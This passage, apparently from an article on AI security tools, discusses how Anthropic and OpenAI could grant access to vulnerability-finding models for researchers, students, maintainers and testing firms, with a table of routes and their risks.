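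When Anthropic introduced the Mythos scans, it offered Claude Security only to customers on its Enterprise plan, which most volunteers don't have. It also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects, beginning with a few large grants. OpenAI takes expressions of interest from maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure organisations through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but doesn't guarantee them anything. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes another approach, Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

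### Which route suits whom

| Applicant | Most suitable route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher with a public record | Published work, then wider access after good conduct | A good record can hide private crime |
| Skilled newcomer | A trial period with limited access | A patient attacker can wait |
| Volunteer maintainer | Tested patches from an output-only product, free of charge | Nobody has time to review them |
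| Student | Vouching by a university, with access limited to practice machines | A careless sponsor |
| Small testing firm | An independent accreditor that contacts past clients | Fees, or invented clients |
| Person in an unsupported country | Patches sent through the open-source project | No access for their own research |

Students are probably the easiest group to help, because they can practise on artificial targets. A university could run the practice machines and block connections to anything else, so even a student who misbehaved would have nothing real to attack. The organisers of a competition like the one Campbell and colleagues studied could arrange access for a weekend and end it when the event closes.

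An independent researcher who wants to write exploits is a harder case. Published work can justify initial access, but the developer should still limit the researcher's targets and monitor how they use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI could test this approach by admitting a few hundred individuals with strong records to a restricted version of their red-team tiers. The results would also show whether applicants need an employer to qualify.

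Changing the evidence requirements would not help people in unsupported countries, because Anthropic excludes them whatever they can prove. It also excludes Chinese-controlled companies, even if they operate elsewhere. Reporting a flaw to a software maker in China is also complicated, because the maker must tell a government ministry within two days, perhaps before users are safe. For shared open-source software, a developer can avoid much of this problem by giving the project a finished patch, which protects users in every country once they install it.
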